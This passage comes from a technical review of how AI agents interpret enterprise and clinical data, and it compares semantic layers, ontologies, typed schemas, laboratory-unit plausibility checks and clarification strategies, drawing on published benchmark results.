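Removing the companies' ready-made glossaries changed accuracy by less than three points when agents had file access. The stronger agents found the same definitions in the original documents. An organisation with good written policies may therefore not need to rewrite them as a glossary for agents.

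But few organisations have documents this good. In SynthCorp, 91% of the facts an agent needs name the exact table, column or code, and 93% of documents include pieces of SQL. The SAP customers that Bodensohn and colleagues studied had columns whose meaning nobody had written down. SynthCorp is more realistic about outdated documents, since in 64% of tasks an older version of a needed fact exists elsewhere in the company's files.

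### Semantic layers against text-to-SQL

The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) points out that a semantic layer gives the model an easier task than writing SQL. The model matches the question to a defined metric instead of working out how to calculate it.

In *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*, Ganz and Perigaud (2026) compared the two approaches on 11 insurance questions, with 20 attempts at each. They work at dbt Labs, which sells a semantic layer.

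| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL, original tables | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| Semantic layer, original tables | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Text-to-SQL, three tables added | 90.0% | 84.1% |
| Semantic layer, three tables added | 98.2% | 100.0% |

On the original tables, the semantic layer scored 100% on eight questions and 0% on the other three. According to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*, those three need joins that the layer can't express. The company then had a language model write as few new tables as possible to cover all 11 questions, so the new tables were tailored to the test.

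The new tables improved results more than the semantic layer did. They raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's text-to-SQL score by 25.5 points, and switching from text-to-SQL to the semantic layer added another 8.2. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the gains were 19.6 and 15.9 points. A company without a semantic layer could get a good part of the benefit by giving its agents simpler tables with clear names.

Ganz and Perigaud argue that the semantic layer returns an error message when it can't answer and never silently returns wrong data. The error messages are an advantage, but the second claim assumes that the model always requests the right metric. A valid request for the wrong metric produces no error, and in a smaller run, Claude Opus 4.6 answered only about 87% of the covered questions correctly.

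Eleven published questions are also too few to rank products. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 for a rival vendor's system that doesn't need hand-written definitions. It gives dbt Labs' best result as 98.2%, although the company's own table includes a 100%.

*A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) used a much larger test, the 547 tasks of Spider 2.0-Snow, and reports a score of 94.15%. It identifies the risk of fitting the layer to the test as the main remaining problem. That risk is serious here because the audit by Jin and colleagues found errors in most of this benchmark. Unless most of those errors have since been corrected or don't affect the results, a system can reach 94% only by reproducing many of them.

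Pillai (2026), in *GROUND*, separated the effect of definitions from the effect of enforcing them. Pillai, who works at the car-industry company Cox Automotive, wrote 40 questions about US vehicle-safety complaints. Analysts at a manufacturer were allowed to see only complaints about their own company. All of the systems used Claude Opus 4.8:

| What the system had | Correct results | Left out a required filter | Broke the access rule |
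|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 65% | 73% | 33% |
| Schema and definitions | 68% | 0% | 33% |
| Definitions, the access rule and automatic checks | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Adding definitions eliminated the missing filters but raised accuracy by only three points. The share of results that were still wrong, 32%, nearly matches the share of queries that broke the access rule. Only the full system received that rule, so its improvement to 100% accuracy comes partly from giving the model new information and partly from checking its queries.

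### Ontologies

A knowledge graph stores data as entities and the relations between them, using the concepts of an ontology. In *A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs*, Sequeda, Allemang and Jacob (2023) asked GPT-4 business questions about an insurance database. GPT-4 answered 16.7% of the questions correctly when it wrote SQL for the database and 54.2% when it wrote queries for a knowledge graph of the same data. The researchers worked at data.world, whose data catalogue is built on a knowledge graph.

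In 2024, Allemang and Sequeda added a program that checks each query against the ontology. If the ontology allows only policies to have holders, for example, a query for the holder of a claim breaks that rule, and the model can try to repair the query. According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev's summary of the results, accuracy rose to about 72% and the error rate fell to 19.4%, leaving about 8% of questions unanswered. The model also stopped inventing concepts, and its remaining errors were wrong paths between real concepts.

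Such a check can't catch a query that is consistent with the ontology but answers a different question. For example, if the user wants the total paid out in claims and the model adds up the premiums instead, the ontology still allows every relation in the query.

It is also hard to tell how much of the 2023 gain came from the ontology. Building a knowledge graph involves giving concepts readable names and working out the links between tables, which would help a model write SQL as well. On the 11 questions that dbt Labs used from the same benchmark, text-to-SQL accuracy rose from 32.7% with GPT-4 to 64.5% with the 2026 models, and to between 84% and 90% with three extra tables. Newer models with better tables therefore did better without a graph than GPT-4 did with one, although the two sets of questions are not identical.

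### Looking up medical codes

Ontology grounding is easiest to test when the answer is a single code. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 437 expressions that users had typed into a Brazilian search engine, such as the Portuguese for "drug use". The models had to choose a code from the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories, or return nothing if none fitted. The search engine first compared each expression with 73,563 terms and put the 10 to 200 closest matches into the prompt.

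Most of the models' performance came from the search engine. Without search results, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.43. With them it scored between about 0.70 and 0.74, still below the 0.80 from always taking the first search result. Most of the other models beat this simple rule, but not by much, and the best, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87.

Invented codes almost disappeared. The researchers suspect that this was because the prompt contained real ones, though they didn't test it. The models still chose codes too readily, sometimes even for an unintelligible expression. The wrong choices fall into three groups:

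- In 49%, a correct code was among the search results and the model chose a different one, so it ignored evidence.
- In 35%, the expression was too vague for any code, and the model should have returned nothing.
- In 16%, a correct code existed but the search had missed it, so the evidence was missing.

Better search would help only with the last group. Somebody has to ask the user what they meant by the vague expressions. "Chest pain", for instance, has separate codes for pain from the heart, the muscles and the lungs, and another for unspecified pain.

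The LOINC agent in *Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* has a stricter procedure:

1. It translates a Chinese test name into English.
2. It searches a list of LOINC codes for close matches and collects background information about the test.
3. A language model chooses a code five times, and the most frequent choice wins.
4. A program checks that the code has the right format and exists. If it doesn't, the model tries again, up to five times.

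The check confirms that a code exists, but not that it is the right code for the test. In one case, the translation tool turned the Chinese name for mucus threads in urine into "Mucilaginous proteinuria", and the agent chose 2888-6, the code for protein in urine. That code exists, so it would pass the check. Removing the check lowered accuracy by at most three points, while removing the search lowered it to between 0% and 36%.

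The accuracy of about 90% also depends on choosing from a short list of 1,487 common LOINC codes. When the best model had to choose from all 104,054 codes, its accuracy fell to 41% on the Chinese data and 39% on the American data. A hospital could use a short list for its common tests, but a rare test whose code isn't on the list would get a wrong code or none.

On the Chinese data, the agent was right for 85% of the most frequent test names and 93% of the least frequent. A common test such as potassium has separate codes for serum, plasma and whole blood, whereas the name of a rare antibody test often matches only one code. People struggle with the same distinctions. The two trained graduate students who prepared the correct answers agreed on only 63.4% of the codes, and a senior doctor settled the rest.

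Even one of the paper's examples of success is doubtful. The agent looked up the literal wording of "creatinine in blood", a test from an American hospital, and mapped it to 38483-4, the code for whole blood. Like the hospital's glucose test labelled "Blood", this one probably used serum or plasma, so the right code would be 2160-0.

### When the definition is there but the agent doesn't use it

A definition helps only if the agent applies it. One SynthCorp task asked for the number of Bronze members in a loyalty programme as of 21 August 2026. The members table had been overwritten on 26 August, and a history table held the earlier levels. Claude Opus 5.5 counted current Bronze members in all 12 runs and answered 880 instead of 826. In two runs the history table appeared in the tool output, but the model never queried it.

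More documentation can make a weak model worse. Several models were given the full system's prompt, with all its definitions and rules, and tested on a harder set of Pillai's questions. Claude Opus 4.8 got 86% of the results right, compared with an average of 50% with two simpler systems. Llama 3.3 70B got 25%, compared with 32%, and more of its queries failed to run.

A semantic layer deals with ignored evidence better than a document does, because it applies the formula for the agent. The agent can still misread a metric's name and choose "gross sales" when the user needs "net sales". But there are fewer metric names than fields, and someone chose those names with readers in mind.

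### When the definition is wrong

Documentation can't correct a label that is wrong at the source, such as the mislabelled glucose unit. If the wrong unit becomes part of an approved definition, the agent may be more likely to rely on it.

Vendors rightly praise semantic layers for giving the same answer every time, but semantic layers also repeat mistakes. An agent that writes its own SQL will sometimes interpret a question differently on a second attempt, which warns the user that something is unclear. If a metric in the semantic layer is wrong, every report that uses it contains the same error, and asking again won't reveal it. The wrong drug numbers at the Department of Veterans Affairs went unnoticed for over two years even though they came from an official source.

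True statements can also mislead agents. On one question in the test by Ma and colleagues, an agent found the correct answer, then changed it to a wrong one because it took a hint about damaged identifiers, which applied to other questions, as a sign of a mistake. Without the hints, the agent was right in two of five attempts. Listing the tables a note applies to would make this kind of error less likely.

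### Who writes the definitions, and what they leave out

The people who know what a field means are often not the people who maintain the database. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an agent on 50 questions from five parts of the online marketplace Thumbtack. To grade the agent, experts in each part had to write down the required tables, filters and steps, which is much the same knowledge that a semantic layer needs. Only the 10 finance questions had complete answers of this kind.

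The agent worked from schema lookups and queries. On the finance questions, the stronger of two models used the required table in half of its runs. It changed its tables or its interpretation between runs on 41 of the 50 questions. In one run it chose the wrong revenue table and still came within about 0.3% of the correct figure, so nobody would have noticed the mistake from the answer alone. Kolli and colleagues argue that written definitions would not be enough without software that makes the agent follow the required steps. Their study doesn't test this, but Pillai's results suggest the same.

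A language model can write a first draft of the definitions, as it did for dbt Labs, or compile them from the data, as in *Companion Agents*. This works for facts found in the database, such as which codes occur in a column. The model can't determine whether a cancelled order counts as revenue, because the finance department decides that. If the model guesses and nobody reviews the draft, the guess becomes the company's official definition.

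Definitions also go out of date. If the Czech bank introduced a second code for loans, its semantic layer would count those loans as deposits until somebody changed the metric. The codes and the definition would have to change together, which is easier if the same team is responsible for both. Khoeurn and colleagues saw a similar effect when descriptions still contained old column names.

No set of definitions covers every question. When a metric is undefined, a strict semantic layer returns an error, while an agent that writes its own SQL from a list of definitions may make up a definition. In Pillai's harder test, the system had instructions to refuse metrics that weren't on the approved list, but in all three runs Claude Opus 4.8 answered a question about "year-over-year change" with its own growth formula. Many analysts would accept that answer because the calculation is standard. The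 test also included the phrase "complaint severity index", which has no standard meaning, so an agent that answered it would be making up the metric.

Ganz and Perigaud recommend using the semantic layer for important figures and text-to-SQL for everything else. If an agent switches between the two by itself, a user can get an approved figure for one question and a guess for the next, in the same format. Each answer should therefore include the definition used and whether it was approved.

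## Typed schemas and automatic checks

A typed schema restricts what a field may hold or what a program may do with it. Ordinary software can enforce these restrictions, so a schema, unlike a written definition, works even if the agent ignores it. When a record breaks a rule, the software reports a mistake that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

### What each kind of rule catches

Developers usually write such rules in JSON Schema, a standard for describing what a piece of JSON may contain. The original glucose record had a bare 5.4, the date 03/04/2026 and the status "F". If the hospital knows that its laboratory uses mmol/L, day-first dates and the HL7 status table, it can return this record instead:

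`{"test":"GLU","value":5.4,"unit":"mmol/L","collected":"2026-04-03","status":"final"}`

A schema can then require every later record to have the same form. The table shows which errors each kind of rule would catch in a glucose record and which it would miss.

| Rule | Example | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | The value is a number | "pending", or "5.4 mmol/L" as text | 5.4 in the wrong unit |
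| Format | Dates are written year-month-day | 03/04/2026 | 2026-03-04, if the server swapped day and month when converting |
| Permitted values | The status is final, preliminary or corrected | "F" | A preliminary result marked final |
| Unit | The unit is mg/dL or mmol/L | A missing unit | A mmol/L value labelled mg/dL |
| Range | A value in mg/dL is between 40 and 400 | 5.4 mg/dL | 154 typed in place of 145 |
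| Operations | No averaging of values in different units | An average of 5.4 mmol/L and 97 mg/dL | An average of blood and urine glucose, both in mg/dL |

The unit rule and the range rule have to work together, because 5.4 is normal in mmol/L and almost certainly wrong in mg/dL. JSON Schema can express this as a condition:

`{"if":{"properties":{"unit":{"const":"mg/dL"}}},"then":{"properties":{"value":{"minimum":40,"maximum":400}}}}`

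Of the rules in the table, only the range rule helps when the evidence is wrong, for example when the instrument measures in mmol/L but someone has set the label to mg/dL.

JSON Schema has some gaps. In its 2020-12 version, the keyword "format" is only a note by default, so a validator may accept 03/04/2026 in a date field unless the developer turns on format checking. No standard keyword compares two fields, so a rule that the collection time must come before the reporting time needs separate code. Restrictions on operations also need other software.

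A person also has to determine what a value means before a schema can specify it. Someone at the hospital, for example, has to find out that the laboratory reports in mmol/L. If that person gets it wrong, the schema will enforce the wrong unit on every record.

### Units that a program can understand

A unit stored as free text, such as "mg per dl", is hard for software to check. The Unified Code for Units of Measure (UCUM) defines unit spellings that a program can parse, such as "mg/dL", "mmol/L" and "mm[Hg]" for millimetres of mercury. FHIR recommends UCUM for health records, and LOINC suggests a UCUM unit for some of its codes. UCUM accepts both "l" and "L" for litre, so a program that parses it could have matched the units for the 59 laboratory codes where German hospitals and their national search tool differed only in that letter. It could also have converted between the units for the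 177 codes where they differed by a power of ten.

A program cannot convert glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L using the units alone. Each substance has its own conversion factor, so the program must also be told that the substance is glucose.

Some programming languages make units part of a number's type. In an example from *Decidable By Construction* (2026), the compiler accepts force minus mass times acceleration, but if the programmer writes velocity instead of acceleration, it rejects the expression before the program runs. The same check would stop an agent's code from adding a glucose value in mg/dL to one in mmol/L, but not from adding a glucose value to a cholesterol value, since laboratories report both in mg/dL.

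Checks like this help weaker models most. In *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system for finding physical laws, a language model assigns dimensions, such as length divided by time, to each quantity in a problem. An automatic check compares the answer with reference records, and the model can then revise it once. The revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15.0 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.0 for GPT-5 mini, which made only isolated mistakes. In a problem about sand grains, however, six trials failed because the checker's corrections and citations were inconsistent, even though all the initial dimensions were right.

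### Output schemas in the Model Context Protocol

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that declares an output schema must return results that fit it, and the receiving software should validate them. A documented change to the protocol lets these schemas use all of JSON Schema 2020-12, including conditions like the one above. Before that change, the result had to be a single object.

Most tools don't declare an output schema. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,856 tools from 100 popular servers. Every tool had an input schema, but only 234 (13%) had an output schema. *Structured Content vs Content*, a developer's survey from June 2026, covers the code of 22 open-source servers. Eighteen return only text, and three return typed data together with text. The remaining one, from the database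 company Supabase, has a schema for every database tool, but its software removes the schemas before they reach the agent.

Existing schemas are generally well formed. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from the protocol's public registry and was able to start 195. None of the 2,766 tools on those servers had a serious schema error. These schemas may still lack units or meanings, because a schema that specifies only "number" is valid.

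Output schemas often lack units partly because software generates them. The Model Context Protocol's official Python toolkit builds the output schema from the function's declared return type. That type contains no unit, so in the protocol's temperature examples "degrees Celsius" appears only in the description. A developer who wants a program to check the unit has to add a unit field by hand.

Typed output can make the unit harder to see. The specification's plain-text example of a weather result contains "Temperature: 72°F", while its typed example has only the number 22.5. If the software passes the typed result to the model without the schema, the model doesn't get the unit. It's safer to put the unit in the record itself.

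### Valid values with the wrong meaning

Format checks can't detect a valid date that belongs to the wrong event. For example, a blood sample's collection date and reporting date both pass, so an agent that uses one in place of the other gets no error. Separate, clearly named fields for the two dates help more than a stricter format. If a record has both dates, a program can also reject it when the reporting date is earlier than the collection date, but this check won't catch the error if a clerk enters the reporting date in both fields.

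The schema that Kate and colleagues show for company filings has this weakness, because "filingDate" and "period" both have the type "string". The period is the one a report covers, so an annual report for 2025 might have a filing date in February 2026. An agent asked for the forms filed in 2025 could filter on "period" by mistake and still return valid dates. Similarly, in the flight question, Helsinki's code, HEL, and Stockholm's, ARN, are both valid, so no format rule would have caught the model's wrong answer.

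A closed list of permitted values causes a different error when the right option is missing. If an agent has to save the unlabelled 5.4 in a chart that accepts only "mg/dL" or "mmol/L", it can't record that the unit is unknown, so it has to guess or give up. If it guesses, the chart will contain a definite unit that nobody checked. Adding "unknown" to the list avoids this if the agent uses it.

Models don't always choose such an option when they should. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, took 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, removed the correct option from each and let models reply "ABSTAIN". The instructions told the models to abstain if no listed option was valid, and a wrong choice cost a point. These are some of the results:

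| Model | Correct on the original questions | Chose a wrong option after the right one was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.3% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% |

Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time on questions it had answered correctly in every original run. Changing the penalty made little difference, but the wording of the instructions mattered. Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had reliably solved before when the prompt mentioned only the penalty, and on 9.1% when the prompt said that there might be no valid option. A schema's description should therefore state when to use "unknown". However, these were mathematics questions, which differ greatly from laboratory units. On a small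 set of questions from other subjects, GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time, compared with 14.4% in mathematics.

Developers can also force a model's output to fit a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the rules. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this method on tool calls. Llama and Mistral models already wrote calls in a valid format, and constrained decoding did not change their accuracy. With Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of validly formatted calls by 15.5 percentage points but the share of correct calls by only 5.5. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tested models on extracting data from documents, reports that accuracy can fall under constrained decoding even when the output is valid. It also found that the three big providers each support only part of JSON Schema, so some rules may be unavailable.

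### Whether a schema helps an agent read the data

Seeing a schema may help an agent even when no program enforces it. Kate and colleagues added a schema of the tool output to the prompt and report that accuracy rose by up to 12%. They also report that all 15 models improved when writing code to extract the answer, but only seven did when answering directly. Their detailed results differ slightly from this summary, with Devstral Small not improving with code and six models improving when answering directly. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers for five of the models.

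| Model | Code, no schema | Code, with schema | Direct answer, no schema | Direct answer, with schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 75.4% | 83.2% | 28.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 75.1% | 65.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62.4% | 74.3% | 70.0% | 70.4% |
| Devstral Small | 67.2% | 67.1% | 63.4% | 64.0% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 32.5% | 45.1% | 51.9% | 38.3% |

The difference between code and direct answers probably comes from what the schema contained. The researchers generated it from the response with a standard tool, so it listed the fields' names, nesting and data types but not their meanings. A program needs the structure to locate a value, and wrong assumptions about types were a common cause of crashes. A model that reads the response directly can already see the structure, so the schema is mostly extra text for it.

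A schema also can't replace the data. Models that wrote code did worse when they saw only the schema than when they saw both the schema and the full response. One schema, for example, showed that the price was a string but not that every price began with "USD". The three similar room-name fields would all have had the same type, so this kind of schema would not help an agent choose between them.

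### Rules about what a column allows

A type can also describe what an agent may do with a column. In *The Value Semantics Layer*, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) give each column a small record containing its role, the operations it allows, the conditions for using them, the evidence for these entries and a confidence score. Software infers these records by profiling the database.

For example, a bank's transactions table has a "balance" column. The software finds that it contains positive and negative numbers, that the rows group by account, and that some accounts stay negative for several transactions in a row. It then assigns the column a type for states that change over time. If an agent looks for accounts with a "sustained negative balance", the type rules out the simple filter `balance < 0`, which would include an account that was overdrawn once. The query has to follow each account through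 time. The bank still has to decide how long "sustained" is.

Mahmud and Kandogan tested this on 124 of the 153 failures from their earlier study of requests that need interpretation. They left out the 29 that depended on an official definition. They gave GPT-4o one of four kinds of help:

| Help | Fully resolved, out of 124 |
|---|---|
| A data dictionary with plain column descriptions | 17 |
| The same facts as the types, written as prose | 20 |
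| The types, placed in the prompt | 35 |
| The types, used to plan the query and check it | 51 |

The prose and the types contained the same facts, so the increase from 20 to 35 suggests that the form of the information matters. In the last setting, a program put the relevant rules into the agent's plan and checked the query. If the query broke a rule, for example by adding up account numbers, the model had to rewrite it.

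The automatic rejection itself may have contributed little. It happened in 6% of cases, or about seven, while the enforced version resolved 16 more cases than the prompt alone. Most of the gain must have come from the planning instructions or from chance. The results by category are less favourable than the total:

| Category | Cases | Types in the prompt | Types enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative words, such as "severe" | 43 | 18 | 24 |
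| Processes over time, such as "sustained" | 40 | 3 | 16 |
| Calculated quantities, such as "total repayment" | 20 | 11 | 8 |
| Which field is evidence for what | 21 | 3 | 3 |

All of the improvement came in the first two categories, which mostly concern vague or misunderstood requests. In the last two, the ones that can count as misread data, the number of resolved cases fell from 14 to 11 out of 41. Mahmud and Kandogan think the planner sometimes ruled out valid calculations. For the last category, they conclude that an agent may need to ask the user or have explicit business definitions, since the difficulty is in choosing the right field.

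The study is also a weak test. It used only GPT-4o, ran each case once, and relied on the researchers' own judgment of which cases were resolved. Some of the planning rules match phrases that also occur in the test requests, so they might not work on new wording. Every case had failed before, so the test can't measure how often enforcement would break a query that used to be right, though the fall in the quantity category suggests that this happens.

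Simpler rules are more reliable, but they cover less. One rule in *DRL* (2026), a system for checking generated database queries, requires every column a query uses to exist in the table or subquery it comes from. The rule flagged 46 (12%) of 382 GPT-4o queries that had run but returned the wrong result, so the other 336 used real columns and were wrong for some other reason.

An organisation can catch more errors by writing rules for its own data. Pillai's system checks each query for approved formulas, permitted links between tables, required filters and access rights before running it, and the model gets up to three chances to fix a violation. One table has a row for each line on a repair order, so counting rows for three orders with two, three and one lines gives six repairs. A rule therefore requires counting distinct order numbers, which gives three.

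This system had no violations of the filter or access rules with any of the four models tested, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the same program both enforced the rules and scored the results. The checks did not make weak models accurate, and Llama 3.3 70B still did poorly on the harder questions. The model also still had to decide whether to ask the user about an undefined term. In Pillai's main experiment, the full system used about five times as many tokens as plain text-to-SQL.

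### Plausibility checks on laboratory values

A plausibility check is an automatic test of whether a value is possible for the meaning assigned to it. It's useful because it compares the label with the value and doesn't take the label for granted. The largest documented example comes from ConcertAI, a company that combines the health records of about 10 million US cancer patients. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson describe how it corrects laboratory results using only the test's LOINC code, the unit and the number. The method relies on three lookup tables:

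- **Code conversion.** This table lists pairs of code and unit that contradict each other, with a better code for each. If a result has a code for glucose by mass but the unit mmol/L, the software changes the code to 15074-8, which is glucose in moles.
- **Reasonable range.** For each code, this table gives one preferred unit, a minimum, a maximum and the typical value. For glucose in blood, it is mg/dL, from 40 to 400.
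- **Unit conversion.** This table has the multiplier for each pair of units. It also lists known labelling errors, for which the software changes the unit and leaves the number alone.

The software accepts a change only if the resulting number falls in the reasonable range. Suppose a glucose result is recorded as 95 g/dL. Converting it gives 95,000 mg/dL, far above the limit of 400. If somebody left the "m" off "mg/dL", the value is 95 mg/dL, which is in the range, so the software treats the label as a typing error and changes only the unit. If the result is 0.095 g/dL, changing only the unit would give 0.095 mg/dL, which is too low, so the software converts the value to 95 mg/dL.

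A range check can reliably distinguish two units only if the conversion factor between them is larger than *b*/*a*, where *a* and *b* are the lower and upper limits of the plausible range. For glucose, *b*/*a* is 400/40 = 10. The factor between mmol/L and mg/dL is 18, and between g/dL and mg/dL it is 1,000, so the number alone shows which unit is right, as long as the true value is in the range. For adult body weight, a range of 40 to 200 kilograms makes *b*/*a* 5, but the factor between kilograms and pounds is only 2.2, so a weight of 100 is plausible in either unit.

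When both readings of a result are plausible, ConcertAI's software picks the one closer to the median for that test. This can go wrong for tests with a wide range. Kappa light chains, protein fragments that some blood cancers produce in large amounts, range from 0.1 to 5,000 mg/L. Suppose a result is recorded as 5 mg/dL, and the software must either convert it to 50 mg/L or treat the unit as a mistake and read it as 5 mg/L. The paper lists a median of 68.7 and a mean of 25.9, so the software would choose 50. But the two figures may be swapped, because results like these usually include a few very high values that pull the mean above the median. If the median is really 25.9, the software would choose 5, a tenfold difference in the patient's result.

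### What the 99.7% measures

Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson applied the method to 6.3 billion results covering 428 codes. The share of results with the correct unit rose from 73.1% to 99.7%, and the share with any unit rose from 92.7% to 99.8%. The number of codes with the correct unit on at least 99% of results rose from 125 to 370.

However, "correct" here means the preferred unit in the method's own range table. The software converts units to the preferred ones, so a high score afterwards shows mainly that it ran as designed. The starting figure also overstates the error. A platelet count has the same value in 10⁹/L as in thousands per microlitre, the preferred unit, but a count in 10⁹/L was classed as nonconforming until the software renamed the unit.

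The researchers compared the distribution of corrected values with that of known correct values and investigated differences. This would reveal a rule that was wrong for a whole group of records, but not occasional mistakes, and nobody compared a sample of corrected results with the laboratories' originals. The software added units to about 450 million results that had none. Most of those units are probably right, but the study can't show how many. The three other datasets in the evaluation were parts of the same company's database, so they are not a fully independent test.

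The ranges also exclude some real patients' results. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson set the limits at or near the values that cut off the lowest and highest 0.5% of results. A glucose of 35 mg/dL is a medical emergency that does occur, but if the result has no unit, the software won't fill one in because 35 is below the limit of 40. The same applies to a result of 600 mg/dL. If a result is already labeled mg/dL, the software doesn't change it, but the researchers suggest that analysts could use the range to flag unusual results for exclusion or review. Excluding them would remove some of the sickest patients.

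The tables themselves can be wrong. The paper prints two wrong codes for glucose and gives a multiplier of 1 for converting g/L to mg/dL, when the right factor is 100. These may only be printing errors, but if the software used that multiplier, a glucose of 0.95 g/L would become 0.95 mg/dL instead of 95. The range check would then reject the change, so it is worth having the check as well as the table.

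Some mistakes can't be detected from the number alone. Naliyatthaliyazchayil and Stenerson acknowledge that the method struggles to correct the specimen type when a test has similar units in two specimens, such as glucose in blood and urine. They also say the method is meant for research data, not for decisions about individual patients.

An agent could use the same kind of range more cautiously, to identify values that need a closer look. A glucose of 5.4 mg/dL would make it check the unit, and a glucose of 35 mg/dL would make it alert the nurse. In both cases, it should keep the record. If the software around the agent discards every result that fails a check, the agent may report that the patient has no glucose result, and that error is harder to notice than an odd number.

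Some systems use a second language model, instead of a range, to judge whether a result makes sense. In *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026), this model receives the user's question, the query and the first few rows of the result. If someone asks how many support tickets there are and gets hundreds of rows instead of one number, the model rejects the result and the system tries again. It is instructed to accept anything roughly plausible. That avoids false alarms, but a revenue figure from the wrong date column would look plausible and pass.

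ConcertAI's software also logs the original values, the rule it applied and the reason in every record it changes, so that anyone can reverse the change. An agent that fills in a missing unit could do the same. The next reader of the chart would then see "5.4, unit assumed to be mmol/L" and could find out from the log that the laboratory never supplied a unit.

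## Asking the user for clarification

An agent can ask the user what a piece of data means before it settles on one reading. The answer can supply information missing from the documents, schema and values, such as whether 03/04/2026 in a laboratory record means 3 April or 4 March. But each question takes the user's time, and asking helps only if the agent notices the ambiguity and the user knows which reading is right.

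### When a question is worth asking

Let *p* be the chance that the agent's preferred reading is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong reading and *c* the burden of asking the user. If the user's answer would show which reading is right, the agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose answering a question takes the nurse 1 unit of effort, and sorting out a wrong date in the agent's summary would take 4. If the agent thinks the two dates are equally likely, it should ask, because guessing would lead to an expected 0.5 × 4 = 2 units of effort. If another record from the same system has the date 25/04/2026, the system probably writes the day first, and the chance of a wrong reading falls to perhaps 1%. The expected effort from guessing is then only 0.04 units, so asking would waste the nurse's time.

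By contrast, the agent should ask about the glucose value of 5.4 with no unit. Even if it is 99.9% sure that the unit is mmol/L, mistaking a life-threatening result for a normal one might do 10,000 units of harm, so the expected harm of guessing is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this rule. The value of a question is the expected value of the agent's best action after the answer, minus the value of its best action now. The difference matters when the agent has a cautious option. If it can order a repeat glucose test at a penalty of 3 units, it no longer has to risk the 10, so the question is worth only 3. That still justifies asking the nurse, but not waking a laboratory manager, which carries a penalty of 5.

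The researchers tested the rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The models estimated the probabilities, simulated the possible answers and asked the most valuable question if its value outweighed the burden of asking it. In 18 of 20 conditions, the rule matched or beat the best alternative, including methods tuned by hand for each task.

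The researchers set the penalties in these tests, but a hospital would have to decide for itself how bad a misread unit is. The rule also relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that is wrongly certain will calculate that a question has no value and not ask it.

### Which question to ask

If several things are unclear, the agent has to choose what to ask about. In *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) choose the question that should reduce uncertainty the most. They measure uncertainty in bits as entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each reading. The expected information gain is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, weighted by the probability of each answer.

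With two equally likely dates, the entropy is 1 bit. If the agent asks "Was this sample taken on 3 April or 4 March?" and gets a reliable answer, only one date remains possible and the entropy falls to 0, so the information gain is 1 bit. Asking which ward the patient is on would leave both dates equally likely, so the gain would be 0.

Qiu and colleagues work through a request for employees "who joined after 2020 in sales". Their system considers four possible queries:

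| Joining date | Columns returned | Department | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 January 2020 | All | Sales | 0.4 |
| After 1 January 2020 | ID and name | Sales | 0.2 |
| From 1 January 2021 | All | Sales | 0.2 |
| From 1 January 2021 | ID and name | Sales and marketing | 0.2 |

The entropy over the possible queries is 1.92 bits. If the system asks about the department, there is an 80% chance that three queries remain, with 1.5 bits of entropy, and a 20% chance that only one remains, with zero entropy. The expected entropy after asking is therefore 1.2 bits, a reduction of 0.72 bits. Asking about the date would reduce the entropy more, by 0.97 bits.

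Asking which columns to return would also gain 0.97 bits, although a few extra columns do little harm, while a wrong date could add a whole year of new employees. Dong and colleagues' main objection to such methods is that information gain ignores how much harm a mistake would do. In the glucose example, the unit has an entropy of only 0.011 bits, so information gain would score the question about the date almost 90 times higher, even though the question about the unit is worth five times as much (10 against 2).

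When mistakes are about equally serious, expected information gain is a good guide to what to ask the user. Qiu and colleagues tested it on 290 questions for which their model did not clearly favour one candidate query. Choosing what to clarify by expected information gain led to the right result in 76.6% of cases, compared with 70.1% for choosing at random.

### Asking only when the answer matters

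An agent that can run queries can test whether an ambiguity affects the result. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas". The query returns two rows if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. The system writes and runs a query for each reading, and asks the user only if the results differ. The question shows both results, which are easier to compare than two descriptions of a filter.

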